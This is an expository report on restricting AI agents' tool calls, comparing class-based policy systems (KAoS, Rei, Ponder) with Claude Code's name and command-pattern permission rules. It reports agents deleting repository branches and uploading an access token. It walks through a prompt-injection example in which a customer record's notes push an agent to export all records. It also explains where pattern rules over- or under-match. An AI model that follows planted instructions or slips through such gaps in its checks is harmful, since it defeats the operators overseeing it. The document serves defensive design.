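# Restricting AI agents by the meaning of their actions or by the names of their tools

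## What a rule about an agent's actions can refer to

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. In current agents, a person states a task in ordinary words and a language model chooses operations that might accomplish it, such as querying a database or sending a message.

People who deploy an agent usually want rules that limit what it may do, because agents can take harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents that the company logged internally with its own models. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Much of the difficulty in writing such a rule is specifying which actions it covers. People think of actions by what they do (deleting, paying, disclosing), while the software that applies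 the rule receives a tool's name and some arguments.

### How a tool call is made, and where a check can stop it

A language model only produces text. To act, it emits a *tool call*, which is a request to run a named function or command with given arguments. The *host* is the application, such as a coding assistant, that runs the model and passes its tool calls on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for Claude models. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model replies with the tool's name and a structured set of arguments. The host runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which may then emit another tool call. The model receives only the tool's schema and results, never the code behind it.

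Many tools come from outside the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for servers to offer tools to language-model applications. The host requests a list of tools from each server, which may change over time, and later calls the tools by name. The protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), defines a tool by its name, a description, an input schema and a few optional fields. Names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and a rule that mentions `search` may cover both when its author meant only one.

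The natural place for a check is the gap between the model's request and its execution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, lets users attach their own program at that point. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the host passes this program the tool's name and input before the call runs. If the program returns a denial, the host blocks the call and gives the model the reason. *Agentao* (2026), a description of a runtime for embedding agents in other software, writes the decision as a function:

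D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T is the set of tools, A is the set of possible arguments, Σ is the state of the run, and P is the policy in force. "Prompt" means asking a person. Including Σ lets a check depend on earlier events in the session as well as on the current call, and some calls can't be understood without that history.

Checks can also run outside the host. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has carried the tool's name in a header of the web request, where a network gateway could read it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems that intercept a browser's web requests or confine the processes in which MCP servers run. These systems can catch effects that a check in the host would miss, but they have to work with raw requests and file accesses, which are even harder to match to the words of a policy than tool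 calls are.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The developer's application usually receives the request and the result together, after the operation has finished. The developer can choose not to enable such a tool but usually cannot stop an individual call to it.

### One policy and four calls

Suppose a company gives its support staff an agent under this policy: *the agent may look up customer records but must not delete them or send them outside the company.* The policy rightly separates reading from disclosure since, as Zhou and Zhang put it, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. In one afternoon, the agent makes four tool calls, whose names are invented for this example.

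| Call | Tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup | `get_customer` | `id: 4417` |
| The export | `ledger_sync` | `segment: all, target: hub-2` |
| The script | `bash` | `python tidy.py` |
| The push | `bash` | `git push origin main` |

The lookup is easy to classify because the company's administrator has known the tool for a year and knows that it returns one record and changes nothing. The administrator learned this from experience with the tool, and the call itself doesn't contain that information. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an external service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. If `get_customer` did so overnight, the policy would forbid the call, but the host would receive the same call as before.

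The export uses `ledger_sync`, a tool that the company installed this morning. A tool with that name might copy a file to the next room or send all the customer records to a contractor. Searching the name for suspicious words finds nothing, and the same search would raise a false alarm over a harmless tool called `export_help_text`. *ToolFence* (2026), an authorization system for agents, instructs the model that classifies its tools to read descriptions and schemas as a whole and not to infer risk from substrings in names. Descriptions and schemas are better evidence than names, provided the descriptions are true. *ToolFence* assumes that the operator controls the descriptions, but a newly installed tool normally comes with text written by its supplier. Even an honest description can't establish whether the address `hub-2` belongs to the company, because the supplier has no way of knowing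 that.

When the agent runs `tidy.py`, the host receives the same text whether the script sorts a spreadsheet or empties the customer table. The agent wrote the script a minute earlier, through a separate call that only created a text file. Its contents are on disk and in the session's history, but a check that examines one call at a time doesn't use them when the agent runs the script. Even reading the file may not reveal what the script will do, because a program can assemble its commands as it runs from pieces that look harmless individually, or fetch its instructions from somewhere else.

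The push is hard to classify for a different reason. Everyone knows that `git push` copies code changes to another repository, but the command doesn't show whether that repository is public or what the changes contain. `origin` is a local nickname for an address that git looks up in a configuration file. A setting at the hosting service makes the repository at that address public or private, and somebody can change it at any time. The contents matter because publishing code doesn't break a rule about customer records unless a developer has left real customer records in the test data. The case is ordinary, and Anthropic included pushes to untrusted repositories among the data-theft attempts it generated to test its own permission system.

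### Text, labels, classes and written descriptions

The simplest rule refers to the text of the tool call. It might allow `get_customer` by name or match a pattern in a command. An example in Anthropic's hooks documentation applies to shell commands that match `rm *` (`rm` deletes files) and denies those containing `rm -rf`. The computer only compares strings, so whoever writes the pattern has to work out beforehand what the matching commands do.

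A rule can instead refer to a label on the tool, for instance by letting any tool marked "read-only" run without approval. MCP's tool annotations are labels of this kind, supplied by the tool's server. A tool's label stays the same from one call to the next, which works well enough for `get_customer` but badly for `bash`, because one label has to cover every possible shell command.

A rule can also refer to an *action class*, a set of actions defined by shared properties such as actor, target or effect, whatever tool performs them. *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* (Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) compares three policy systems, two of which, KAoS and Rei, were built to govern software agents. Its KAoS example defines a class of encrypted communications from members of domain A to destinations outside that domain, without naming any program. KAoS keeps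 such classes in an *ontology*, a machine-readable set of classes, their relations and the constraints on them. An ontology supports *subsumption*, which means that every member of one class must also belong to another, so a rule on the wider class covers the narrower one. If "emailing a customer record to a supplier" falls under "sending a customer record outside the company", a rule prohibiting the second also prohibits the first.

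The classes can be simpler. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools by four effects. A pure tool only computes from its arguments, a read tool looks at data without changing it, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo. The last two differ in the consequence of a call, regardless of how the tool produces it. Sending an email counts as destructive in this scheme because nobody can make its readers forget it, even though the only change in the sender's mailbox is one more item. They observe that a policy over effects is the same for a calendar and a shop. Four effects are too few for the customer records, however. Deleting a record and mailing one are both destructive, but the policy permits mailing a record to a colleague, so the rule also needs a property for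 the destination.

Finally, the rule can stay a written description in ordinary language, interpreted by a *model judge*, a language model that decides before a call runs whether the written policy and the user's request permit it. Claude Code's model judge is instructed to give an action's real-world impact more weight than its surface text, and it is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans. A *compiled check* combines a written description with a fixed rule. A person or program derives the fixed rule from a written policy before deployment, and the host evaluates it on each call.

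### Grounding

All of these need a bridge between a concrete call and the kinds of action the policy mentions. *Grounding* means deciding which action class a concrete tool call belongs to. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, give it a compact form. A tool call is a pair c = (u, θ), where u is the tool and θ its arguments. Grounding turns this pair into

x = ⟨a, E, R, C⟩

in which a is the action class, E the effects, R the role each argument plays and C the context, including where the tool came from and where the argument values came from. For the export, a would be "transfer of customer records" and E "a copy now exists at the recipient". R would record that `segment` selects the data and `target` names the recipient. C would note that the tool is new and whether the user or some document supplied the value `hub-2`. The host starts with only u and θ. Everything else has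 to come from somewhere.

An otherwise correct rule fails if it is grounded incorrectly. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The system turns this policy into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service correctly validates the credential but delivers to Bob. Their general condition is that every effect the controls allow, when translated into the policy's vocabulary, must be one the policy permits. Controls stricter than the policy meet this condition but prevent useful work.

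The four kinds of rule differ mostly in who does this translation, or grounding, and when. With a text pattern, the administrator does it mentally while writing the pattern, and the computer has no record of the reasoning. With a label, the tool's supplier does it once for all future calls. With a rule over classes, grounding is an explicit step that somebody has to build. A model judge does it anew for each call, usually without naming a class.

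### Attacks and error rates

An agent can break a policy through eagerness or an honest mistake, or because it is following somebody else's orders. In *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in a post on tool labels that this works because language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. In the example, a customer might be able to edit the notes field of his own record and type there that support agents should run `ledger_sync` on all segments before closing a ticket. Looking up the record would then lead to the export. Xiong and colleagues note that an injection can also alter the arguments of a call. This is harder for a check to catch, because the agent calls the tool the user wanted and only the recipient is wrong.

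Tests of these systems often report a *false-negative rate*, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and a *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions that it blocks. When most actions are harmless, even a low false-positive rate can mean many needless interruptions. Suppose ten of 1,000 calls are dangerous, and a check lets through two of those ten and blocks 20 of the 990 harmless calls. Its false-negative rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is about 2%, but 20 of the 28 calls it blocks are harmless.

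The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It measures the agent and the check together, so the rate may be low because the model ignored the planted instructions without the check's help. A check that blocked every call would reduce the rate to zero, so the figure means little unless the testers also report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed.

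### Five questions for every method

Tonti and colleagues wanted a policy language to be expressive, simple to use, enforceable on different platforms, fast enough at scale, and analyzable. These requirements don't cover who decides what kind of action a program is performing. In KAoS, a platform-specific component supplied that classification. Agents that adopt tools from unknown sources have no such component, so two of the five questions below are about classifying actions.

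1. **Does it cover new tools?** The company will install another `ledger_sync` next month. Blocking everything unfamiliar is safe, but it amounts to not having the tool. A method covers a new tool if it can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones without waiting for someone to write a rule about that tool.

2. **Who vouches for the classification?** It may be the supplier, the company's administrator or a model. In the script's case, the agent itself wrote the only account of what the command will do. A classification is worth little if it comes from the party that the rule is supposed to restrain.

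3. **Can its verdict be predicted?** An administrator should be able to work out beforehand what will happen to `git push origin main`, and should get the same answer twice. Predictable is not the same as right. A rule that always allows `python` is perfectly predictable and will pass any script at all.

4. **Can the rules be checked for conflicts in advance?** Suppose a colleague adds a rule that lets the agent send billing records to an outside accountant. Billing records contain customer records, so the new rule permits what the old one forbids. The company can find this out when the colleague writes the rule, or when an agent acts on it.

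5. **What does it cost per call?** Comparing two strings costs next to nothing, a second model takes time and money, and a question to a person takes up attention. Even a small cost adds up if the host pays it on every call. The labour of writing and maintaining the rules comes on top, and a method that is cheap per call may simply have moved its expense there.

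## Rules over classes of actions in KAoS and Rei

KAoS and Rei are policy systems from the early 2000s. Their designers expected software agents to work across many platforms, so the rules refer to classes of actions. Both systems borrowed their ontology languages from the Semantic Web, an effort to give web data machine-readable definitions.

### How KAoS defines an action

The core KAoS ontology has more than 100 classes, according to Tonti and colleagues. These classes describe actions, actors, groups, places, computing resources and policies. Developers add the classes their application needs, so the support company would add one for customer records. KAoS can also add and delete classes while the application runs.

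A KAoS policy defines a class of actions and has one of four types, which determines how the policy applies to those actions. A positive authorization permits them, a negative authorization forbids them, a positive obligation requires them, and a negative obligation waives such a requirement. Because the class is defined separately from the type, an administrator can compare the actions that two policies cover without first considering the policies' types.

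One example policy permits members of domain A to send encrypted communication to outsiders. Its action class covers actions that belong to the class `EncryptedCommunicationAction`, whose `performedBy` values are all members of domain A, and whose `hasDestination` values are all non-members. A positive authorization controls this class and has a priority of 10, a time stamp, and enforcement at the sender's side. The permission covers both an email and a file transfer if the ontology classes them as encrypted communication.

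The conditions are easier to work with in the notation of description logics, the family of logics behind the Web Ontology Language (OWL). KAoS used OWL's predecessor, DAML, and its developers planned to move to OWL. Writing C for the permitted class and A for the members of the domain:

C ≡ EncryptedCommunication ⊓ ∀performedBy.A ⊓ ∀hasDestination.¬A

Here ≡ means "is defined as", ⊓ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The expression ∀hasDestination.¬A describes things whose destinations *all* lie outside A, while ∃hasDestination.¬A describes things with *at least one* destination outside A. *A Survey on how Description Logic Ontologies Benefit from Formal Concept Analysis* (Sertkaya, 2011) illustrates the difference by defining a landlocked country as Country ⊓ ∀hasBorderTo.Land and an ocean country as Country ⊓ ∃hasBorderTo.Ocean. A "for all" condition also holds when there is nothing to check,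 so a country with no borders would count as landlocked.

The DAML listing for domain A is weaker than the formula. It declares the class a subclass of each condition, which makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient. Given an encrypted message from a member to an outsider, a reasoner therefore couldn't infer that the permission covered it. The same paper's second example defines its class as an intersection of conditions, which allows that kind of inference. The rest of this section treats the domain A class as an intersection too.

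In the second example, professors may send final examination grades to their students, but only by encrypted communication and after the institute's director has approved. The KAoS version defines the permitted action as an encrypted communication from professors to students, with the director as approver. Grades are mentioned only in the class name, `ExaminationGradePolicyAction`, which a reasoner treats as an arbitrary label, so the policy permits a professor with the director's approval to send any encrypted message to any student. It may also permit messages without approval, because DAML's `toClass` is a "for all" restriction, which an action with no approver satisfies unless the ontology separately requires one.

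Adding a property for the type of data would fix the missing grades. The phrase "their students" is harder to express, because it relates the sender of a particular message to its recipient. UMBC ebiquity's *Rei*, the project page from Rei's developers, notes that OWL cannot directly express some relations of this kind and that Rei has variables for them. KAoS could use its theorem prover to go beyond description logic, but the example doesn't. A policy over classes can therefore leave out part of what its author intended, just as a text pattern can, and a well-chosen class name makes the omission hard to notice.

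### Subsumption and conflicts between rules

*Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines subsumption in terms of models. A model of an ontology is any way of assigning individuals to its classes and properties that makes all its axioms true. A class D subsumes a class C, written C ⊑ D, if every member of C is also a member of D in every model. For example, the axiom EncryptedCommunication ⊑ Communication means that every encrypted communication is a communication.

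If C is a subclass of D, a ban on D also bans C, even if whoever wrote the ban has never heard of C. If a developer later adds encrypted instant messages as a subclass of communication, every existing ban on communication will cover them. Permissions spread to subclasses in the same way, which is more worrying, because a permission to communicate also covers every kind of communication added later.

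A permission on C and a ban on D conflict when some action could belong to both classes. They are free of conflict only if the ontology O rules such an action out:

O ⊨ C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement follows from the ontology, and ⊥ is the empty class. This is again a question about subsumption, so an engine that tests subsumption can look for conflicts before any agent acts. KAoS does this when a user tries to add a policy, using algorithms built on Stanford's Java Theorem Prover. Tonti and colleagues mention one query that checks whether any ban covers the same action or a subclass of it. That query alone would miss classes that only partly overlap, such as encrypted messages and messages to outsiders.

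Suppose an administrator now adds a ban on all outside communication by members of domain A. Copying the condition ∀hasDestination.¬A from the permission would be a mistake. A message to an outsider with a colleague in copy has one destination inside A, so it would escape the ban. The ban needs "at least one":

D ≡ Communication ⊓ ∀performedBy.A ⊓ ∃hasDestination.¬A

To find the conflict, take any action x in the permitted class C.

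1. x is an encrypted communication, and the ontology places that class under communication, so x is a communication.
2. The condition on who performs the action is the same in both classes, so x satisfies it.
3. All of x's destinations lie outside A. If the ontology also has an axiom that every communication has a destination, then at least one of them lies outside A.

So x belongs to D, and therefore C ⊑ D, which means the new policy forbids everything the old one permits. Without the axiom in step 3, the reasoner couldn't derive C ⊑ D, because a communication with no destination would belong to C but not to D. The policies would still conflict, since an ordinary encrypted message to an outsider could belong to both classes.

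KAoS tries to resolve a conflict by ordering the policies by precedence. The permission has priority 10. If higher numbers take precedence and the administrator gives the ban priority 5, encrypted messages to outsiders go through and unencrypted ones don't. If the ban has priority 20 instead, the permission has no effect. In both cases, an encrypted message sent to an outsider and copied to a colleague remains forbidden, because C requires every destination to lie outside A. The administrator probably didn't intend that, and conflict detection won't reveal it because the message falls under only one of the two policies.

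KAoS can also generate new "harmonized" policies. In this case, a ban on D ⊓ ¬C would forbid all outside communication except the permitted kind, so it would no longer overlap with the permission. Somebody still has to choose, because the software cannot determine whether the administrator meant to make an exception or to withdraw the permission.

The usefulness of these checks depends on what people have put into the ontology. Suppose the support company forbids sending customer records outside and permits sending help texts. Unless an axiom declares that no help text is a customer record, an item could be both, and the test for possible overlap reports a conflict. Such axioms are often missing. According to He and colleagues, people often leave ontologies underspecified on purpose so that others can reuse and extend them. In their own experiments, He and colleagues treated two classes as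 disjoint if declaring them so emptied neither class and no named class was a subclass of both.

A conflict checker could make the same assumption and spare the administrator many false alarms. But it might then miss the conflict created by the colleague's new rule, which lets the agent send billing records to an outside accountant. A billing record *contains* a customer record but isn't a kind of customer record, so the checker would treat the two classes as disjoint. To catch the conflict, someone has to record the containment in the ontology and write the ban to cover anything that contains a customer record.

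### From a request to a verdict

KAoS uses two components at run time. An *enforcer* is platform-specific code that intercepts actions. A *guard* stores the policies and responds to the enforcer's queries.

Suppose an agent in domain A requests to send an encrypted message to a partner company through its platform. The enforcer stops the request and sends the guard a description of the action, with its type, performer and destination. The guard checks whether any of its stored policies cover the action. If the permission has precedence over the ban, the guard approves the action and the enforcer lets the message go.

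Each domain has a default for actions that no policy explicitly permits or forbids. Tonti and colleagues call the default "democracy" if it permits these actions and "tyranny" if it forbids them.

The guard typically finds its answer by what the paper calls intelligent lookup, without logical inference. This is meant to improve performance and robustness, since a local lookup doesn't have to wait for a theorem prover or depend on a remote service. The theorem prover runs earlier, when an administrator adds a policy or asks what the existing ones imply. Tonti and colleagues publish no timings, so they don't show how much time the lookup saved or how long it took per action.

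The guard also relies on the enforcer describing the action correctly. In KAoS, a programmer has to write code by hand for each platform to recognise a particular operation as, say, an encrypted communication. For the policy on grades, the programmer has to locate the professors' agents and intercept every attempt to send data to a student's agent, perhaps by adding code to the professors' agents. The enforcer must then query the policies with a suitable description of the action.

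Tonti and colleagues said that writing an enforcer is usually difficult and requires a deep understanding of the action class and how it maps to the platform. They thought the gap between a policy and its implementation usually "cannot be completely overcome in an automated manner", but expected it to matter less as programmers built up libraries of enforcers for common actions.

That expectation was reasonable for the systems KAoS governed. They included a handful of agent platforms, and one enforcer for a platform's messaging could serve every agent on it, even agents written without KAoS in mind. Today's agents gain a new operation with every tool installed, so the manual work has to continue.

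A default applies only after a description of an operation has reached the guard. If an operation bypasses every enforcer, the guard never receives a description of it, and the operation runs even under a tyranny.

### When membership cannot be proved

OWL ontologies use the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement that doesn't follow from the ontology may still be true. In an example from He and colleagues, an ontology contains the single axiom that paella has chicken as an ingredient. A reasoner can't determine from this whether paella can also contain chorizo. Most databases, by contrast, treat what they don't contain as false. If someone isn't in the customer table, the program concludes that they aren't a customer.

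The open-world assumption suits a web of data on which nobody has a complete view, but it causes trouble for a rule about outsiders. Suppose a message is going to the address `hub-2`, which isn't on the list of members of domain A. A person reading the list would probably conclude that `hub-2` is an outsider. An OWL reasoner can't prove that `hub-2` is or isn't a member, because the list may be incomplete, so it can't determine whether the ban on outside communication applies to the message.

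An enforcer must still either allow or block the action. If it applies only policies that provably cover the action, the ban doesn't apply and the enforcer uses the default. Under a democracy, the message goes to the unknown address despite a ban on communicating with outsiders. A tyranny blocks the message, but would also block one to a new colleague whom nobody had registered yet. The administrator can resolve the uncertainty by declaring that the domain has exactly the listed members. Because OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing, the administrator must also declare that `hub-2` is distinct from each member.

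"For all" conditions are harder still to prove. The permission on C requires *every* destination of the message to be an outsider. Even if the partner company is provably an outsider, the message could have a second destination that nobody has recorded. The enforcer can see the recipient list, so it can state that the message has exactly one destination, but only if its programmer thought to include that step. The ban on D needs only one proven outsider, so when information is missing, a ban of this form is easier to establish than the permission.

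Sertkaya illustrates the benefit of the same logic with an ontology that records only that Portugal is a country, that the Atlantic is an ocean and that Portugal borders the Atlantic. From these facts, a reasoner derives that Portugal is an ocean country. A reasoner could likewise use facts about a message's parts to derive that the message is an outside communication. At run time, however, KAoS typically used lookup instead of such inference, and Tonti and colleagues don't explain how the lookup treated an address that was on no list.

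### Rei's actions and rules

Rei describes an action mainly by what it requires and what it changes. Kagal designed the language at HP Labs (*Rei*, 2002) and developed it further at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, for settings where people with mobile devices find and use nearby services. Rei runs on Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer answers a query by trying to prove it.

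In a paper on this later version, Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, represent an action as

action(Name, Targets, Preconditions, Effects)

One example of an action in Rei is printing a page. The target is a particular printer, the preconditions are that it has a cartridge and enough paper, and the effect is one fewer sheet in the tray. For a database, the suggested approach is to treat deleting a record as an instance or subclass of a general class of domain actions. Like KAoS, Rei therefore has a class hierarchy, but each action in Rei also includes a description of what it does.

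The engine infers the state of the world after an action from the action's stated effects. The query `canPerformAction` checks whether an agent has the right to perform an action, and `doPerformAction` also updates the engine's facts with those effects. The action itself happens elsewhere, and the engine doesn't monitor it. If the description of `ledger_sync` omits that it leaves a copy with the recipient, the engine's facts will be wrong from the first export onwards.

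Rei's rules use deontic concepts, which are concepts of what somebody may or must do. Its rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations correspond to the four policy types in KAoS. This rule lets every employee of the university use a printer:

has(X, right(printAction1, (employee(X, 'UMBC'))))

The variable X can stand for any agent, and the rule applies to agents for which `employee(X, 'UMBC')` is true. Variables also make "their students" easy to express. The Rei version of the grades policy includes the condition `student(Stud, Prof)`, which requires each recipient to be a student of the professor sending the grade.

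Some policies concern a sequence of actions. Kagal and colleagues point out that permission to do A and then B differs from permission to do A together with permission to do B. They added operators for doing actions in order, choosing between them, repeating one, or doing it only once. A similar problem arises for the support agent, which may read customer records and may email outsiders but must not email them what it finds in those records. The engine supported the operators only for rights, however, so it could permit a sequence but not yet prohibit one.

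Rei also lets agents change each other's rights by sending messages. An agent that has a separate right to delegate can delegate a right to another agent and later revoke that delegation. A delegation can require a condition, such as the delegator's employment, to hold either continuously or only at the time of delegation. If it must hold continuously, the delegation lapses when the delegator leaves the company. Delegation lets people closer to the work grant permissions that the central policy didn't foresee.

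Rei resolves conflicts when they occur. If its engine finds both a right and a prohibition while answering a request, it looks for a *meta-policy*, a rule about how to interpret other rules. A meta-policy can give one named rule priority over another, such as Mark's right to print over the rule against it. It can also let prohibitions prevail over rights, or the reverse, for certain actions or agents. By default, meta-policies about the action come before those about the agent, and a general setting comes last. In Kagal's original design, prohibitions win if the policy's author provides no meta-policy.

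Kagal and colleagues call the engine consistent and complete because it allows or denies every request and never does both. Its decision may still not be the one the administrator intended. With the colleague's new rule about billing records, the conflict would surface when the agent first tried to write to the accountant. If nobody had set a priority, the engine would apply the prohibition and the accountant would receive nothing. KAoS, given a suitable ontology, would have reported the conflict as the colleague was adding the rule. Kagal and colleagues saw the value of detecting conflicts in advance and were still looking for a feasible way to do it.

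Rei differs most sharply from an OWL reasoner in how it handles negation. In Rei, `not(...)` is true when the engine cannot prove the condition inside it. An unlisted address therefore always gets a definite answer, but the answer depends on how the rule is worded. For the unlisted address `hub-2`, a rule that prohibits sending to any address not provably inside the company blocks the message, while a rule that permits sending to any address not provably outside allows it. The two rules are equivalent as long as every address is on one of the lists, so an administrator could easily choose between them without noticing the difference.

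Rei's engine only answers queries, so another program has to intercept each action and enforce the answer. In a prototype called Vigil, which controlled access to devices such as printers and lamps in "smart" rooms, a service manager received each request and consulted a security agent that reasoned over Rei policies.

Policies in different organisations also need a way to share terms, and Tonti and colleagues note that this requires agreement on a common ontology. *The Rein Policy Framework for the Semantic Web* (2005), from MIT CSAIL, later relaxed this requirement by letting each policy have its own ontology and connecting policies through rules. People have to write these rules, and a mistake in one can make a correct policy apply to the wrong actions.

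### Ponder's rules over named methods

Tonti and colleagues use Ponder, a policy language from Imperial College London, as their example of a system without an ontology. Ponder governs software objects through their *methods*, the named operations that other programs can call. Its unit of protection is the individual method (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*).

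One Ponder policy forbids trainee test engineers from calling `performance_test()` on any router in a given group. Ponder arranges users and resources in groups that resemble file directories, so a rule can cover thousands of routers, but the rule still identifies the action by the method's name.

Someone writing the grades policy in Ponder has to know that messages pass through an object called `CommunicationChannel` with a method called `communication`. The Ponder rule checks that the data are grades and that the recipient is one of the sender's own students. The KAoS class leaves out both conditions, so the Ponder rule is more faithful to the policy for that one channel. If the institute installs a second channel with a method called `post`, the Ponder rule doesn't cover it.

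Policies that name methods are much easier to enforce. A small program with the same interface as the channel can check each call before it reaches the channel and pass on the permitted ones. Tonti and colleagues attribute Ponder's wide adoption to how directly its policies can be turned into working code. But they also note that Ponder compiles its policies into Java code, so an administrator can't change them while the system runs, and that the language can't specify a default for actions that no policy mentions.

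Researchers were detecting policy conflicts before anyone added ontologies. *Conflict analysis for management policies*, by Lupu and Sloman, describes several kinds, such as an obligation to do something that another policy forbids. Ponder has a prototype tool for detecting such conflicts. Without an ontology, though, the tool has limited ability to compare actions described at different levels of abstraction. For example, it cannot relate a permission on `communication` to a ban on `post`, even if both methods send the same message to the same person.

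Ponder can, however, catch a conflict that comparing permissions with bans would miss. Damianou and colleagues give a rule against letting the same person both submit and approve a budget. The conflict is between two permissions, each harmless on its own, so there is no ban to compare them with. The rule searches the policies for people who hold both permissions. It identifies the two actions by the method names "submit" and "approve", so it would miss a budget system that called its first step "lodge".

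### The four calls

The support company could write its policy as bans on two classes of actions. One ban would cover any deletion of a customer record, and the other would cover any transfer that carries a customer record to at least one destination outside the company. Both classes are easy to define without mentioning a tool. The outcome of the agent's four calls would then depend on the enforcers.

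For `get_customer`, a programmer writes code that describes each call as reading one customer record. Neither ban applies, so the lookup runs if a permission or a permissive default allows it. If the tool later starts forwarding data, the enforcer will still describe the call as a read, because the description is based on what the programmer knew when writing the code.

Nobody has written such code for `ledger_sync`, which arrived this morning. If the host routes every call through a general enforcer, the guard receives a description with no useful class and applies the default. In a tyranny, the default blocks the export until a programmer has studied the tool, and in a democracy it lets the export run. Once the programmer has described the tool's action as a transfer of records, the ban covers it without any change to the policy, although the company must still record whether `hub-2` belongs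 to it.

When the agent runs `tidy.py`, an enforcer at the command line can report only that the agent is running a program. The ontology can't classify running a program as a kind of deletion, since most programs delete nothing. The company could instead put an enforcer at the database, where a request to empty the customer table looks the same whichever program sends it. That enforcer would have to trace the request back to the agent, but it wouldn't need to analyze the script. The most attractive result of using a rule over classes is that an administrator can add enforcement at a better place without rewriting the policy.

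The push takes the most work to describe, because the description has to include who can read the repository and whether the changes contain customer records. The ban specifies where to record these facts but not how to find them. If a search for customer records finds nothing, a careful programmer also has to decide whether to report "contains none" or "none found", which lead to different conclusions under the open-world assumption.

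### Evidence of use

Tonti and colleagues say that KAoS had been deployed in applications ranging from coalition warfare to teamwork between people and agents in space missions. They list several compatible agent platforms, including CORBA and the CoABS Grid, a military research network for agents. This is reasonable evidence that the design worked on more than one platform. They don't report how many policies these applications had, how often enforcers misdescribed an action or how much work each enforcer took.

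Four of the paper's six authors had also written papers on KAoS, and the paper finds that ontologies have more advantages than drawbacks. Its evidence is a comparison of features and one worked policy, with no measurements. The authors hoped to carry out "more formal and thorough analyses" later. Their account of the drawbacks, particularly the difficulty of writing enforcers, is more persuasive because it comes from people with an interest in the system.

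There is less evidence for Rei. Kagal and colleagues use the Vigil prototype to show that the language is feasible, but Vigil used only a subset of it. Tonti and colleagues write that people had used Rei with Fujitsu's Task Computing project, but UMBC ebiquity's page describes the same work as a student "trying to incorporate" Rei into the project.

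## Allowlists of tool names and command patterns

An *allowlist* is a list of tool names or text patterns, and a call that matches an entry runs without further approval. Unlike KAoS, it doesn't require anyone to translate each platform's operations into classes before a rule can apply to them. Claude Code's permission rules work this way, and they also include lists of calls to block and calls to ask the user about.

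### How Claude Code matches a rule

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documents the rule syntax, some of which Anthropic changed between May and October 2026. A rule has the form `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`. `Tool` is the tool's exact name, which Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists for the built-in tools. This name can differ from the label on the screen. The tool labeled "Stop Task" is named `TaskStop`, so a rule for `Stop Task` matches nothing. An MCP tool's name includes its server, so `get_customer` on a server the company configured as `crm` becomes `mcp__crm__get_customer`. Rules can therefore distinguish between tools called `search` on two different servers.

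The optional specifier restricts the rule to some uses of the tool. Shell commands go through a tool called `Bash`, whose specifier is a pattern that the host compares with the command. `Bash(npm run build)` matches only that command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` matches every `git log` command and `Bash(git *)` matches every git command. `Bash(ls *)` matches the file-listing command `ls` with or without options. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program that shows which files other programs have open.

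A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the host ask the user, and an allow rule lets the call run. The host checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. If the settings deny `Bash(aws *)` and allow `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, the host blocks `aws s3 ls`, although that command only lists stored files. A KAoS administrator could have given the narrower permission a higher priority. In Claude Code an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, which is inconvenient but lets people rely on a deny rule without reading all the allow rules. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. For example, in manual mode the host generally asks the user before running a shell command, while in `dontAsk` mode it refuses to run the command.

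Shell commands take more work to check because one line can contain several commands. For example, the settings might allow `Bash(npm test *)`, which runs a project's tests, and the agent might request `cd app && timeout 30 npm test`.

1. The host splits the line at operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`. This gives `cd app` and `timeout 30 npm test`.
2. It removes a few known wrappers, which are commands that only run another command. `timeout 30` is one of them, so the second part becomes `npm test`.
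3. It compares the parts with the deny and ask rules. A match on either part is enough to block the whole line or to ask the user.
4. It checks that every part has permission. `cd app` is on Anthropic's built-in list of read-only commands, provided that `app` is inside the working directory, and `npm test` matches the allow rule. The line runs without a prompt.

Anthropic has made deny rules match more readily than allow rules. The deny rule `mcp__*` covers the tools of all MCP servers, but the host ignores an allow rule written that way and requires the name of a particular server. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule matches it whatever the variable is, while an allow rule matches only if Anthropic lists the variable as safe. Matching errors are therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary permission prompt than to let through an action that should have been stopped.

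### Patterns that cover too much or too little

One program can have very different effects depending on its options. `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it also deletes what it finds. A simple text pattern for `find *` would match both uses. Anthropic's programmers wrote a special case so that `Bash(find *)` doesn't approve a command with `-delete`.

A single allow pattern can match commands with very different effects. An example configuration in Claude Code's May 2026 documentation allowed `Bash(git * main)`. That pattern matches `git log --oneline main`, which shows the project's history, and also `git push origin main`, which sends commits to another repository. The example blocked the push only because it had a separate deny rule for `git push *`. By October, Claude Code was warning users at startup about allow rules of this form.

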